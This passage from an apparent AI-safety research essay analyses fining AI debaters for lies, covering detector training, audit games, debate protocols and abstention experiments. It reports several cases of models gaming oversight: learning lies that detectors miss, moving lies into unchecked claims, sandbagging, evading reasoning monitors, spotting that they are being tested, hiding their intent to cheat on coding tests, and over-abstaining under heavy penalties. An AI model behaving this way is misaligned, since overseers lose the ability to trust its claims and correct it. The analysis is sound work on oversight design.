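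Some algorithms also reduce the effect of a fine. GRPO, a widely used one, generates a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four answers in a group of eight concede and four lie. In 89% of such groups no lie is fined, and GRPO reinforces lying. If the algorithm only subtracts the average, the rare groups with a fine penalize lying enough to offset this. But standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group without a fine, each lie then scores +1 and each concession −1. In a group with one fine, the fined lie scores about −2.6 and the other seven answers about +0.4, whether the fine is 32 or 32,000. Raising the fine therefore doesn't stop the algorithm from reinforcing lying on average.

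Engineers may also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, so that one extreme result cannot derail training. If clipping limits the fine to 10 wins, auditors have to catch one lie in 11. If a check detects a lie 60% of the time, they would need to check about 15% of claims, three times as many as before. Courts have the same problem with defendants who cannot pay. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and may therefore take too little care.

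Where payoffs are frequent and nobody rescales them, training follows Becker's arithmetic fairly well. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small language models whether a short program was correct. Because tests cannot prove a program right, the answer "correct" always earned a modest reward, which made it a safe bluff when the program was faulty. The answer "buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. The honest answer should therefore survive training when its reward, multiplied by the model's success rate at finding such an input, exceeds the reward for bluffing. Across seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere, while some runs below it did in six of the seven.

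The results did not depend only on the average payoff. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded some models by lottery, with the same average payoff at the start but no link to whether the honest answer passed its check. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the nine with real checks stayed honest. With real checks, the models learned to produce better evidence, which increased the reward for honesty. Starting with generous rewards for honesty and cutting them later also helped, which suggests auditing heavily early in training and less afterwards. But excessive incentives did harm. At three times the threshold, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. And when the penalty for a wrong answer in mathematics was four times the break-even level, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems.

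These honest answers succeeded between 66% and 86% of the time at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out the division by the standard deviation. Their results are good evidence for the deterrence condition, but they don't show whether training would respond to a fine imposed on three lies in 100.

Fining a debater in training also differs from punishing a human defendant, because the law mostly deters people it never punishes. Geerken and Gove, in *Deterrence*, describe deterrence as a way of informing potential offenders that they are likely to be caught and punished severely enough to outweigh the gain. Training, by contrast, changes a model through the fines it has actually incurred. A threat in the model's instructions can work only if the model reasons about it.

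In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models chose how to report which parts of a question had influenced their answers, knowing that a verifier would check only some of the reports. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each option, the models overwhelmingly chose the option with the highest payoff, whether or not it was honest. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they adapted to it far less, and they chose the truth much less often even when it had the highest expected payoff. So telling a debater that auditors will fine lies may do little to deter lying unless the debater is also told the expected payoffs. A more capable model might work these out unaided, but it could also work out when lying is worth the risk.

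### When training against a lie detector produced evasion

The closest experiment to a fine for lying is in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its AI assistant either admits this to an executive or says that nothing unusual has happened. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. The detector was a simple classifier that read a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A truthful answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

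A lie therefore scored 1 point more than the truth if it went undetected and 2 points less if it was caught. Since the detector examined every answer, the deterrence condition implies that honesty scores higher on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when Cundy and Gleave trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, it still deceived users more than 85% of the time if the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. One trained model lied in 93% of its answers with a detector that caught 57% of lies, while another lied in 8% with a detector that caught 95%.

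The likely reason is that the condition treats the detection rate as fixed, but training can change it. A detector may catch 60% of the lies in a dataset, but a model that tries many wordings will find some that the detector misses and repeat those. The detection rate for those lies is close to zero, so no fine would deter them.

Cundy and Gleave found two other ways to keep models honest. One was a strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero, but under a weak one the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time. The other was DPO, an algorithm that trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of its own attempts. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Debate training can't easily use DPO this way, because in self-play the model learns from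 its own attempts. Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and they are unsure how the results would carry over to much larger models.

They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, which later work suggests is hard to achieve. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors relied on activations or answer probabilities, and their median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. The fourth, a language model that read the liar's written reasoning,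 scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

These scores determine how large a fine must be to deter lying. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that the detector flags lies 30 percentage points more often than honest statements. If auditors checked 5% of claims, the fine would have to equal about 65 wins. At a balanced accuracy of 0.52 it would have to equal about 500, and at 0.50 no fine would be enough. Cooney and colleagues also re-examined an earlier detector that was reported to catch at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected an error in its calibration, it caught 73.2%, close to the detection rate at which Cundy and Gleave's models turned to lying, though the tasks differ.

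*Features as Rewards* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes training a model to correct or retract its own invented facts, using rewards from classifiers that read internal activations. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system also generated 32 candidates and kept the best. But a debater can win by making things up, so it has a stronger reason to look for falsehoods the classifiers miss.

### Checks with a guaranteed chance of catching a lie

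If a liar can learn to lower the detection rate, designers would like a check with a minimum detection rate that no answer can change. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes one. An AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before hearing any argument, the organizer breaks this claim into a complete list of requirements, such as that a speaker's keynote and panel do not overlap. The organizer then draws one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI system says.

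The organizer can make mistakes, so the method also includes the probability *c* that the organizer carries out the check correctly. The guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim is then *c*/*J*, or 4.5% per check with 20 requirements and a 90% chance of checking correctly. Substituting this for *qd* in the deterrence condition gives a fine of about 21 wins for one random check, which the debater cannot learn to evade through training.

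Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use their checks to decide whether to accept a claim, which takes many more checks than a fine needs. To keep the chance of accepting a false schedule below 5%, an organizer who never errs must see the schedule pass 59 checks in a row. An organizer who errs 1% of the time must see it pass 60, and a correct schedule is then guaranteed only about a 55% chance of passing them all. A fine can deter lying with one check because the check does not have to establish that any particular claim is true.

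The guarantee holds only for claims that somebody can break into a complete list of checkable requirements, and any gap in the list leaves room for a lie. For example, it is easy to check "Expedited passport service takes two weeks" against records, but no such list exists for "Bali is the better holiday."

### Telling a lie from an error

Checking a claim against the facts shows whether it is false, but perjury law also requires that the speaker knew it was false. Suppose an honest debater makes 20 claims per debate and is wrong about one of them. If auditors fine every falsehood, the debater loses as much for this error as for a lie, an average of 0.97 of a win. That is three times the loss from the false alarms above.

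Shavell's comparison of liability rules gives another reason to consider fault when imposing fines. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, so taking care only makes payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care pay nothing, which gives them a stronger incentive to take care and works even on some people who could not pay in full. Similarly, a debater that could avoid every fine by saying only what it believes would have a strong reason to do so, even if clipping kept the fines small.

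Auditors can apply such a rule only if they have evidence of what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The usual test is to ask the same question when the model has no reason to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) relies on a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if researchers had told the model to deceive and it got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. A debate auditor could ask the debater the disputed question outside the debate. If the debater answered correctly there after answering incorrectly in the debate, that would be evidence of a lie, but not proof, because the opponent's arguments might have changed the model's mind. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's false beliefs.

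Models that researchers train to lie may not actually be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it automatically. There is stronger evidence of lying when a model acts on a belief and then denies having it. One of Cooney and colleagues' own models used feminine forms when translating a user's words into French, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

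Reading beliefs from activations is less dependable. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a classifier to a model's activations before training, then applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. The classifier still gave true and false cases clearly different scores, so the models had not lost the distinction, but the scores had shifted. With its original cut-off, the classifier labelled between 55% and 98% of the false cases as true, as the models now did. An auditor who trusted it would have mistaken most of the lies for honest errors.

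### How fines compare with a legal sanction

Spot-check fines do best on two of the six properties of a legal sanction: a penalty larger than the stake and an investigator independent of the opponent. Designers can make the fine as large as they like, as long as the training algorithm does not clip it or rescale it away. Auditors choose for themselves which claims to check, so debaters have no reason to agree to keep quiet about each other's lies.

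Training carries the effect of a fine into later debates through the model's weights, but unlike a disciplinary record, a fine does not lead anyone to audit the debater more closely or trust it less. Fines also rarely reach old lies, because auditors check claims soon after the debate, and a lie that their methods cannot expose at that point goes unpunished. Auditors can collect evidence that a debater knew its claim was false, but they have no reliable test for this, so the designers must choose between fining honest mistakes and letting some liars off.

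The last property, that whoever is fined cares about the loss, matters little during training. After training ends, fines stop working, but developers can still use spot-checks to measure how often the model lies, and use the results to train it further.

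## Lies placed where spot-checks do not reach

The fines calculated so far depend on a single audit rate, which is enough only if auditors pick claims at random and could pick any of them. Most debates will contain claims that no auditor can check, such as what someone said in an unrecorded conversation. And if auditors choose claims by habit, a debater can learn which ones they skip.

Suppose a debater makes 20 claims, and auditors can check only ten of them. They check two per debate, so the average audit rate is 10%. If a check detects 60% of lies, the average chance of exposure is 6%, and the deterrence condition gives a fine of about 16 wins. This is more than enough for the ten checkable claims, because their audit rate is 20% and a fine of just over 7 wins would deter lying. Lies in the other ten claims have no chance of exposure, so no fine, however large, would deter them.

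If a debater responds to the fine by moving all its lies into claims that auditors can't check, the auditors will find no lies and may conclude that the fine has worked, even though the debater lies as often as before.

A debater that can only partly predict which claims will be checked still gains a lot. Suppose it can sort its claims into two equal groups, one with an audit rate of 18% and the other with 2%. The average audit rate is still 10%, but a lie in the second group has a 1.2% chance of exposure, and deterring it takes a fine worth about 82 wins. Designers therefore have to base the fine on the lowest audit rate that the debater can recognise.

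Training reinforces lies that go unpunished, so a debater may drift towards lying in unaudited claims without planning to or even thinking about audits. The models that Cundy and Gleave trained against a lie detector seem to have drifted similarly towards lies that the detector missed.

### A small inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources chooses where to look, and the other player chooses where to break the rules. Suppose Bob is again arguing for a holiday in Bali. He can gain 4 points by lying about how long expedited passport service takes, or 1 point by lying about the price of the hotel. Auditors can check only one of the two claims, but they always recognise a lie when they check it. If they catch Bob, he loses the points he gained and 2 more as a penalty.

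| Bob's choice | Auditors check the passport claim | Auditors check the hotel claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the passport | −2 | 4 |
| Lie about the hotel | 1 | −2 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 0 |

If the auditors always check the passport claim, Bob lies about the hotel and gains 1 point every time. If they always check the hotel claim, he lies about the passport and gains 4. Alternating between the two fails as soon as he learns the pattern. Tossing a fair coin to choose which claim to check also fails, because the passport lie then earns him 1 point on average.

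Let *a* be the probability that the auditors check the passport claim. On average, the passport lie earns Bob 4(1 − *a*) − 2*a* = 4 − 6*a*, and the hotel lie earns him *a* − 2(1 − *a*) = 3*a* − 2. Both averages are zero when *a* is two-thirds, and any other value of *a* makes one of the lies profitable, so the auditors should check the passport claim two times in three. If they checked each claim half the time, they would need a fine of 4 points to deter him. In general, checking two claims equally often requires a fine equal to the value of the more valuable lie, while the best weighting requires a fine of only the square root of the product of the two lies' values.

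If the fine is only 1 point, a single check cannot deter both lies. The auditors do best by checking the passport claim five times in seven, which limits Bob to an average gain of 3/7 of a point. At equilibrium, he lies about the passport in two debates out of seven and about the hotel in the other five. He lies more often about the hotel, even though that claim is less valuable, because the auditors check it less often.

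The auditors can publish their probabilities without helping Bob, as long as he doesn't know the outcome of each draw. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the draw after the debate ends. But suppose there is also a claim that nobody can check, and a lie about it is worth half a point. Bob will tell that lie every time, and the auditors cannot stop him by changing the probabilities.

### Spreading a lie across the whole record

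For questions with an exact mathematical definition, theorists have found a way to give every lie a good chance of being exposed. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can listen to a few randomly chosen sound bites and be nearly certain who won.

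In the formal version, one player argues that the answer to a question is yes and the other that it is no. They take turns writing on a shared record. After they finish, a verifier tosses coins to choose a few bits of the record to read, and the number of bits does not depend on the length of the debate. If the player defending the correct answer plays well, the verifier is always right when that answer is yes and errs at most half the time when it is no. Ten independent readings reduce the chance of error to below one in a thousand. Condon and colleagues prove that such debates exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time.

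Reading so few bits is enough because the players write their moves in a code that spreads each change across the record. One part of the code replaces a string of bits with a list of parities, which record whether each possible selection of bits from the string contains an odd or even number of ones. A three-bit string has eight possible selections, and changing one bit changes the parity of the four that include it. If one bit of a 20-bit string is altered, a random look at the plain string has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, while a random look at the list of parities has a 1 in 2 chance of finding a changed entry.

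The list gets long, with more than a million entries for 20 bits. Condon and colleagues combine this encoding with a more compact code that keeps the growth manageable, and Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later made the record much shorter still. A player might also write something that is not a valid encoding, so the player arguing for yes ends by writing a proof that either the verifier would have accepted the decoded debate or the opponent encoded a move badly.

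This would solve the problem Bob's auditors face, because a lie would be no safer in one part of the record than in another. But the method needs a question precise enough to encode. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem behind such codes, the PCP theorem, is false for computations that consult a black box. Human judgement is a black box, because it answers questions but nobody can inspect its workings. Mathematicians can encode a calculation so that one wrong step disturbs much of the record, but nobody knows how to do that with an expert's opinion that a medical study is flawed.

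### Letting the opponent choose the check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around the black box by letting the opponent choose what the human checks. In the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other picks a step it considers wrong, and a human judges only that step. The human does the same amount of work whether the argument has ten steps or ten million. If an AI drafted a long contract, for example, a human rater would see only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

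The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater's work is also limited to little more computation than solving the problem would take. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If one step in 1,000 is false, a spot-check of one random step finds it one time in 1,000, while an opponent that knows where it is can point it out every time.

But human judgements vary, so in a second version the debaters give probabilities. For example, an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study because it expects three-quarters of human raters to find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, raters examine the study, and the first AI wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

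This version needs an extra condition, because tiny errors in thousands of probabilities could add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if none of the raters' probabilities moves by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the argument.

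A constant number of human judgements can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the protocol as published draws around 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. It guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate raises that chance. The constants presumably suit the proof rather than practical use, and a better analysis might make them much smaller.

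The guarantee also depends on the human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and they leave open what happens when judges are wrong about some group of questions. A lie that judges reliably accept as true is as safe as one that nobody checks, because the chance of detecting it is zero rather than equal to the audit rate.

### Sensitive debate

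Doubly-efficient debate relies on an opponent that can find the false step. Finding it in an obfuscated argument may be far harder than writing the argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the false step.

It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her answer into sub-claims, marking each as true or false. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand determines what the sub-claims together imply.
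2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn Alice's answer. If her argument is too fragile, she loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation.
4. Alice breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and they continue for a fixed number of levels.
5. A human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her and loses otherwise.

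Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about just one would make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%.

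Fractional block sensitivity measures this fragility. It is the inverse of the best chance that Bob can guarantee himself, which makes it about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Designers choose a limit on it in advance. The stability assumption is that a true answer has some supporting argument that stays within this limit at every level.

Bob's weights follow the same principle as the auditors' weights in the inspection game. Suppose Alice claims that a trip is possible because the passport will arrive in time and all three airlines have seats, when seats on two of them would be enough. One lie about the passport could make her conclusion false, but it would take two lies about airlines. Bob gives the passport claim a weight of 1 and each airline claim a weight of one-half, so any set of lies that could make the conclusion false has a total weight of at least 1. The weights add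 up to 2.5, so he picks the passport claim 40% of the time and each airline claim 20% of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a lie, compared with at least 25% if he weighted all four claims equally.

The chances of exposing a lie multiply across levels, so with a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels, a false answer loses Alice the debate at least one time in 64. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the debate uses one human judgement for an argument with nearly a million claims at its lowest level. Li and colleagues would repeat the debate to make exposure likely, and 191 repetitions give a 95% chance. An outside penalty could replace most of these repetitions. By the deterrence condition, a fine equal to 63 wins would deter the lie with a single debate, although training algorithms respond poorly to fines this rare.

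The guarantee in sensitive debate holds for each question separately. Alice can always win when her answer is right, whatever Bob does, and a wrong answer carries the one-in-64 risk on every question. For the earlier prover-estimator debate, the proof of honesty covers all but a small fraction of questions. It therefore has the same weakness as an average audit rate, since the exceptions could be the questions on which a debater gains most by lying. Bob also has a fixed procedure in sensitive debate that works against every lie, whereas in prover-estimator debate he may have to learn a different reply to each dishonest strategy. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train for this reason, but they offer only proofs and no experiments.

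They also prove that nobody can do much better without knowing more about how human judgement works. Suppose the best argument for an answer has a sensitivity of at least 4 at each of three levels. Then any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers from human judgement on that question, including any that an honest Bob predicts for himself. If the checkers ask for fewer, they will rarely look at some set of claims that would reverse the conclusion if false, so they would usually see the same evidence whether the conclusion was true or false.

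This lower bound is the minimum number of answers needed to reach every lie. If an argument depends on all 20 of its sub-claims being true, its sensitivity is 20, and three levels of such arguments would need at least 7,200 answers.

### What ordinary claims lack

Debaters arguing in ordinary language will often fail to meet these conditions. Sensitive debate needs a rule that connects the sub-claims to the conclusion, but people who disagree about whether Bali is the better holiday often disagree about that rule, as when one wants good beaches and another wants a short flight. If the judge chooses the rule, the debate can show what follows from it but not whether it was a good one.

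Many true claims are also fragile. A trip needs a valid passport, a visa, a flight and somewhere to stay, and it fails if any one is missing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their work with examples of companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas in contracts and laws. An honest Alice who defends such a contract could lose because her argument is fragile, without saying anything false. She may be able to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, but one may not exist. The simple form of doubly-efficient debate does not need stability, but it needs judges who always give the same answer to the same question.

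All three methods also rely on eventually reaching something that the verifier can settle. "The manager promised me a refund on the phone" may be as small as the claim can get. If nobody recorded the call, breaking the claim down further only produces more claims that the verifier can't settle. The theory doesn't help the auditors with questions of this sort.

### Evidence from models in training and testing

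Debate theory shows where AI models could place lies that spot-checks would miss. OpenAI's work on systems that were not debating provides some evidence that models might do this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report published in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some sabotage attempts.

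OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, in tests that pushed it to do so. These results are evidence that the model can do these things, but not that it does them habitually. The signs of test awareness raise a separate concern that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

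The problem may also become harder for researchers to detect. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model has to do it before it can deliberately get around a safeguard. As training continues, metagaming may stop appearing in the reasoning that researchers can read.

An earlier OpenAI experiment showed that penalising a model can lead it to hide its misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat on the tests that graded its work. When they penalised it for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues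 advise developers against applying strong training pressure to models' written reasoning.

None of this work involved debaters. A debater makes its claims openly to a judge while an opponent looks for lies. In the coding experiment, the model was penalized for reasoning that mentioned its cheating, so it could avoid the penalty by not mentioning it. A debater has to state a false claim to win with it, so a penalty that makes it drop the claim has worked. The debater could still replace that claim with a false one that nobody can check, and we can't tell from the coding experiment how often that would happen. To find out, researchers could penalize lies in one group of claims, keep a secret answer key for another group, and see whether lying in the second group increases.

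Test awareness also matters less if auditors draw their sample after the debate, because an audited debate then looks like any other while it is under way. It matters more if designers audit heavily during training and stop when the system goes into use. The debater would then only have to detect that training was over.

### Perjury that nobody can prove

Courts have never been able to punish every lie either. If two people talk in private and one later lies under oath about what was said, it is one person's word against the other's unless there is a recording or a letter. Under the older of the two main US federal perjury laws, prosecutors cannot convict on one witness's word without independent supporting evidence. A witness who falsely says "I don't remember" is even harder to convict, because prosecutors would have to prove what the witness remembered.

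But human witnesses rarely know for certain that a lie is safe. The other person may have kept notes, or a friend may talk years later, so a cautious witness may tell the truth for fear of evidence that does not exist. By contrast, if an AI debater is never fined for lies about private conversations, training gives it no reason to avoid them. Better tools might later make some of these claims checkable, but not claims about conversations that left no evidence.

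When designers cannot penalize a lie, they can still reduce what the liar gains from it. They could tell the judge to give no weight to claims that nobody can check, so that Bob would get nothing from inventing a phone call. Honest debaters would also lose some true evidence. Some American states have tried much the same thing with dead man's statutes, which stop people with a stake in a lawsuit from testifying about their dealings with someone who has since died and so cannot contradict them. Many states have since repealed or narrowed these laws, largely because they defeated honest claims too.

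## Hedging and vague claims under heavy penalties

A fine for false claims also changes what honest debaters say. Because auditors may fine honest errors too, every definite statement carries some risk. A debater can reduce that risk by being less specific. For example, "expedited passport service is fairly quick" is harder to prove false than "expedited passport service takes two weeks."

### When precision stops paying

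Suppose a precise claim earns 1 point if it is true and loses *λ* points if it is false. A vague claim on the same subject earns *v* points at no risk, because it still does a little to persuade the judge. A debater with confidence *p* in the precise claim earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*λ* from it on average, which is more than *v* only when

*p* > (*v* + *λ*) / (1 + *λ*).

If *v* is 0.4 and *λ* is 1, the debater makes the precise claim when it is more than 70% confident. Raising *λ* to 4 moves the threshold to 88%. A debater that is 80% sure how long the passport takes would state the time under the smaller penalty but make only a vague claim under the larger one.

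The *λ* in this formula is the effective penalty, not the fine written in the rules, because the debater's choice depends on what a false claim costs on average. Take a fine of 32 wins when auditors catch 3% of false claims. The effective penalty is 0.96 wins, and the threshold is 69%. If the debater had to pay all 32 every time it was wrong, the threshold would be 98%. (When the judge gives an undetected falsehood full credit, the average loss is smaller still, and precision pays at even lower confidence.)

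So a large fine need not cause much hedging if it is rarely imposed. But using the same fine for every claim causes problems when auditors check some claims more often than others. Deterring lies in claims with a 2% audit rate took a fine of about 82 wins. For claims with an 18% audit rate, that fine is an effective penalty of nearly 9 wins, and debaters would avoid making precise claims when they were less than 94% confident. They would therefore be vaguest about the claims that auditors check most. Designers can avoid this by setting each fine according to the claim's own audit rate, which would lower the fine for claims with an 18% audit rate to about 8 wins.

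### Reasons for being vague

A heavy fine for false statements makes vague and misleading answers more attractive, because the fine doesn't apply to them. Bob might be 85% sure that a passport takes two weeks but say "it varies" just to avoid the risk of a fine, which deprives the judge of useful evidence. He might say "expedited service is quick" and, when Alice shows that it takes two months, reply that two months is quick for a passport. Or he might truthfully mention a traveller whose passport came in two weeks and leave out the many others who waited two months. Some vagueness is honest, though. If official sources disagree about passport times, Bob can say "two to eight weeks" and the judge learns as much as Bob knows.

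To encourage honest hedging, Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can defend the admission. Alice might argue that nobody can rank Alaska and Bali because they are too different. To defeat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. For a board game, Alice might say that the outcome takes too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves. She then plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, she was wrong to plead ignorance.

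In the formula, this makes *v* depend on the opponent. A hedge keeps its value unless the opponent shows that the debater could have said more. But the judge has to set the right standard of proof. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. Irving and colleagues point out that designers would notice debaters pleading ignorance all the time, but might miss debaters who should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if their opponents could not win by pointing it out.

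### What penalties have done to models' answers

Researchers have mostly studied abstention, in which a model says "I don't know", rather than vagueness. In each experiment below, a single model answered questions rather than debating. No opponent objected to its hedges, and a grader checked every answer, so an error was certain to be penalized.

By default, models tend to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to each question, with instructions to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the threshold formula with *v* set to 0. A target of 50% corresponds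 to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points, and 90% to 9.

Models imperfectly follow instructions that state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they would have scored higher by declining every question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 models responded even less to penalties on mathematics, medical and science questions. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set the penalty for an error at 100 points.

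Models may still have some sense of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, given no explicit threshold, tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. When errors carry no penalty, the threshold equals *v*, so the model behaved as if "I don't know" were worth about two-fifths of a correct answer.

Training with a penalty has a much larger effect than describing one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for errors. Correct answers earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1 on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with and without documents to consult. The table gives percentages of questions, some calculated by subtracting the others from 100.

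| Model and task | Training | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Penalty of 0 | 11.4 | about 89 | near 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Penalty of 1 | 6.3 | 87.6 | about 6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Penalty of 10 | 2.8 | about 63 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts with documents | Before training | 43.5 | 48.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts with documents | Penalty of 1 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 24.0 |
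| Qwen2.5-7B, facts from memory | Before training | 48.1 | 30.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts from memory | Penalty of 1 | 8.7 | 24.9 | 66.4 |

In mathematics, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 removed about 5 percentage points of errors and 1 point of correct answers. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors, but also nearly 25 points of correct answers, about seven for each error avoided. This behavior was consistent with the model's reward. At a penalty of 10, an answer is worth giving only above 91% confidence, and judging by the model with the smaller penalty, about 88% of the extra answers withheld would have been right.

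The factual results depend on what the model can look up. With documents, Llama gave more correct answers after training than before. Part of that gain came from the training itself, since Llama answered 60.3% of questions correctly even when Wei and colleagues rewarded abstaining no more than a wrong answer. In that setting, however, it answered 39.5% incorrectly. Without documents, Qwen left two-thirds of the questions unanswered after training. A debater that can consult evidence would probably lose fewer correct answers to caution than one relying on memory.

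Penalties can also make a model abstain on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to 10% while it still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. Stopping that run early would have given a misleading result. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle.

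In another mathematics run, the penalty was drawn at random for each problem and stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the randomly penalised model, which had learned to respond mostly to the average. This is some evidence for putting the average loss into the formula.

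Debaters' arguments are closer to essays than to quiz answers, and in longer answers a model can omit things without saying "I don't know". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded two models only for answers in which every sentence had support. Qwen3-4B's share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but its score for covering the points a good answer needs fell from 0.46 to 0.33. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made 8.6 factual claims per answer, down from 19.4, and its coverage fell by more than half. In early runs, its answers shortened sharply within a few training steps.

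### Scoring stated probabilities

Debaters could attach a probability to each claim instead of choosing between a flat assertion and a hedge. A scoring rule then scores that probability against the eventual finding. The rule is proper if a debater gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually believes.

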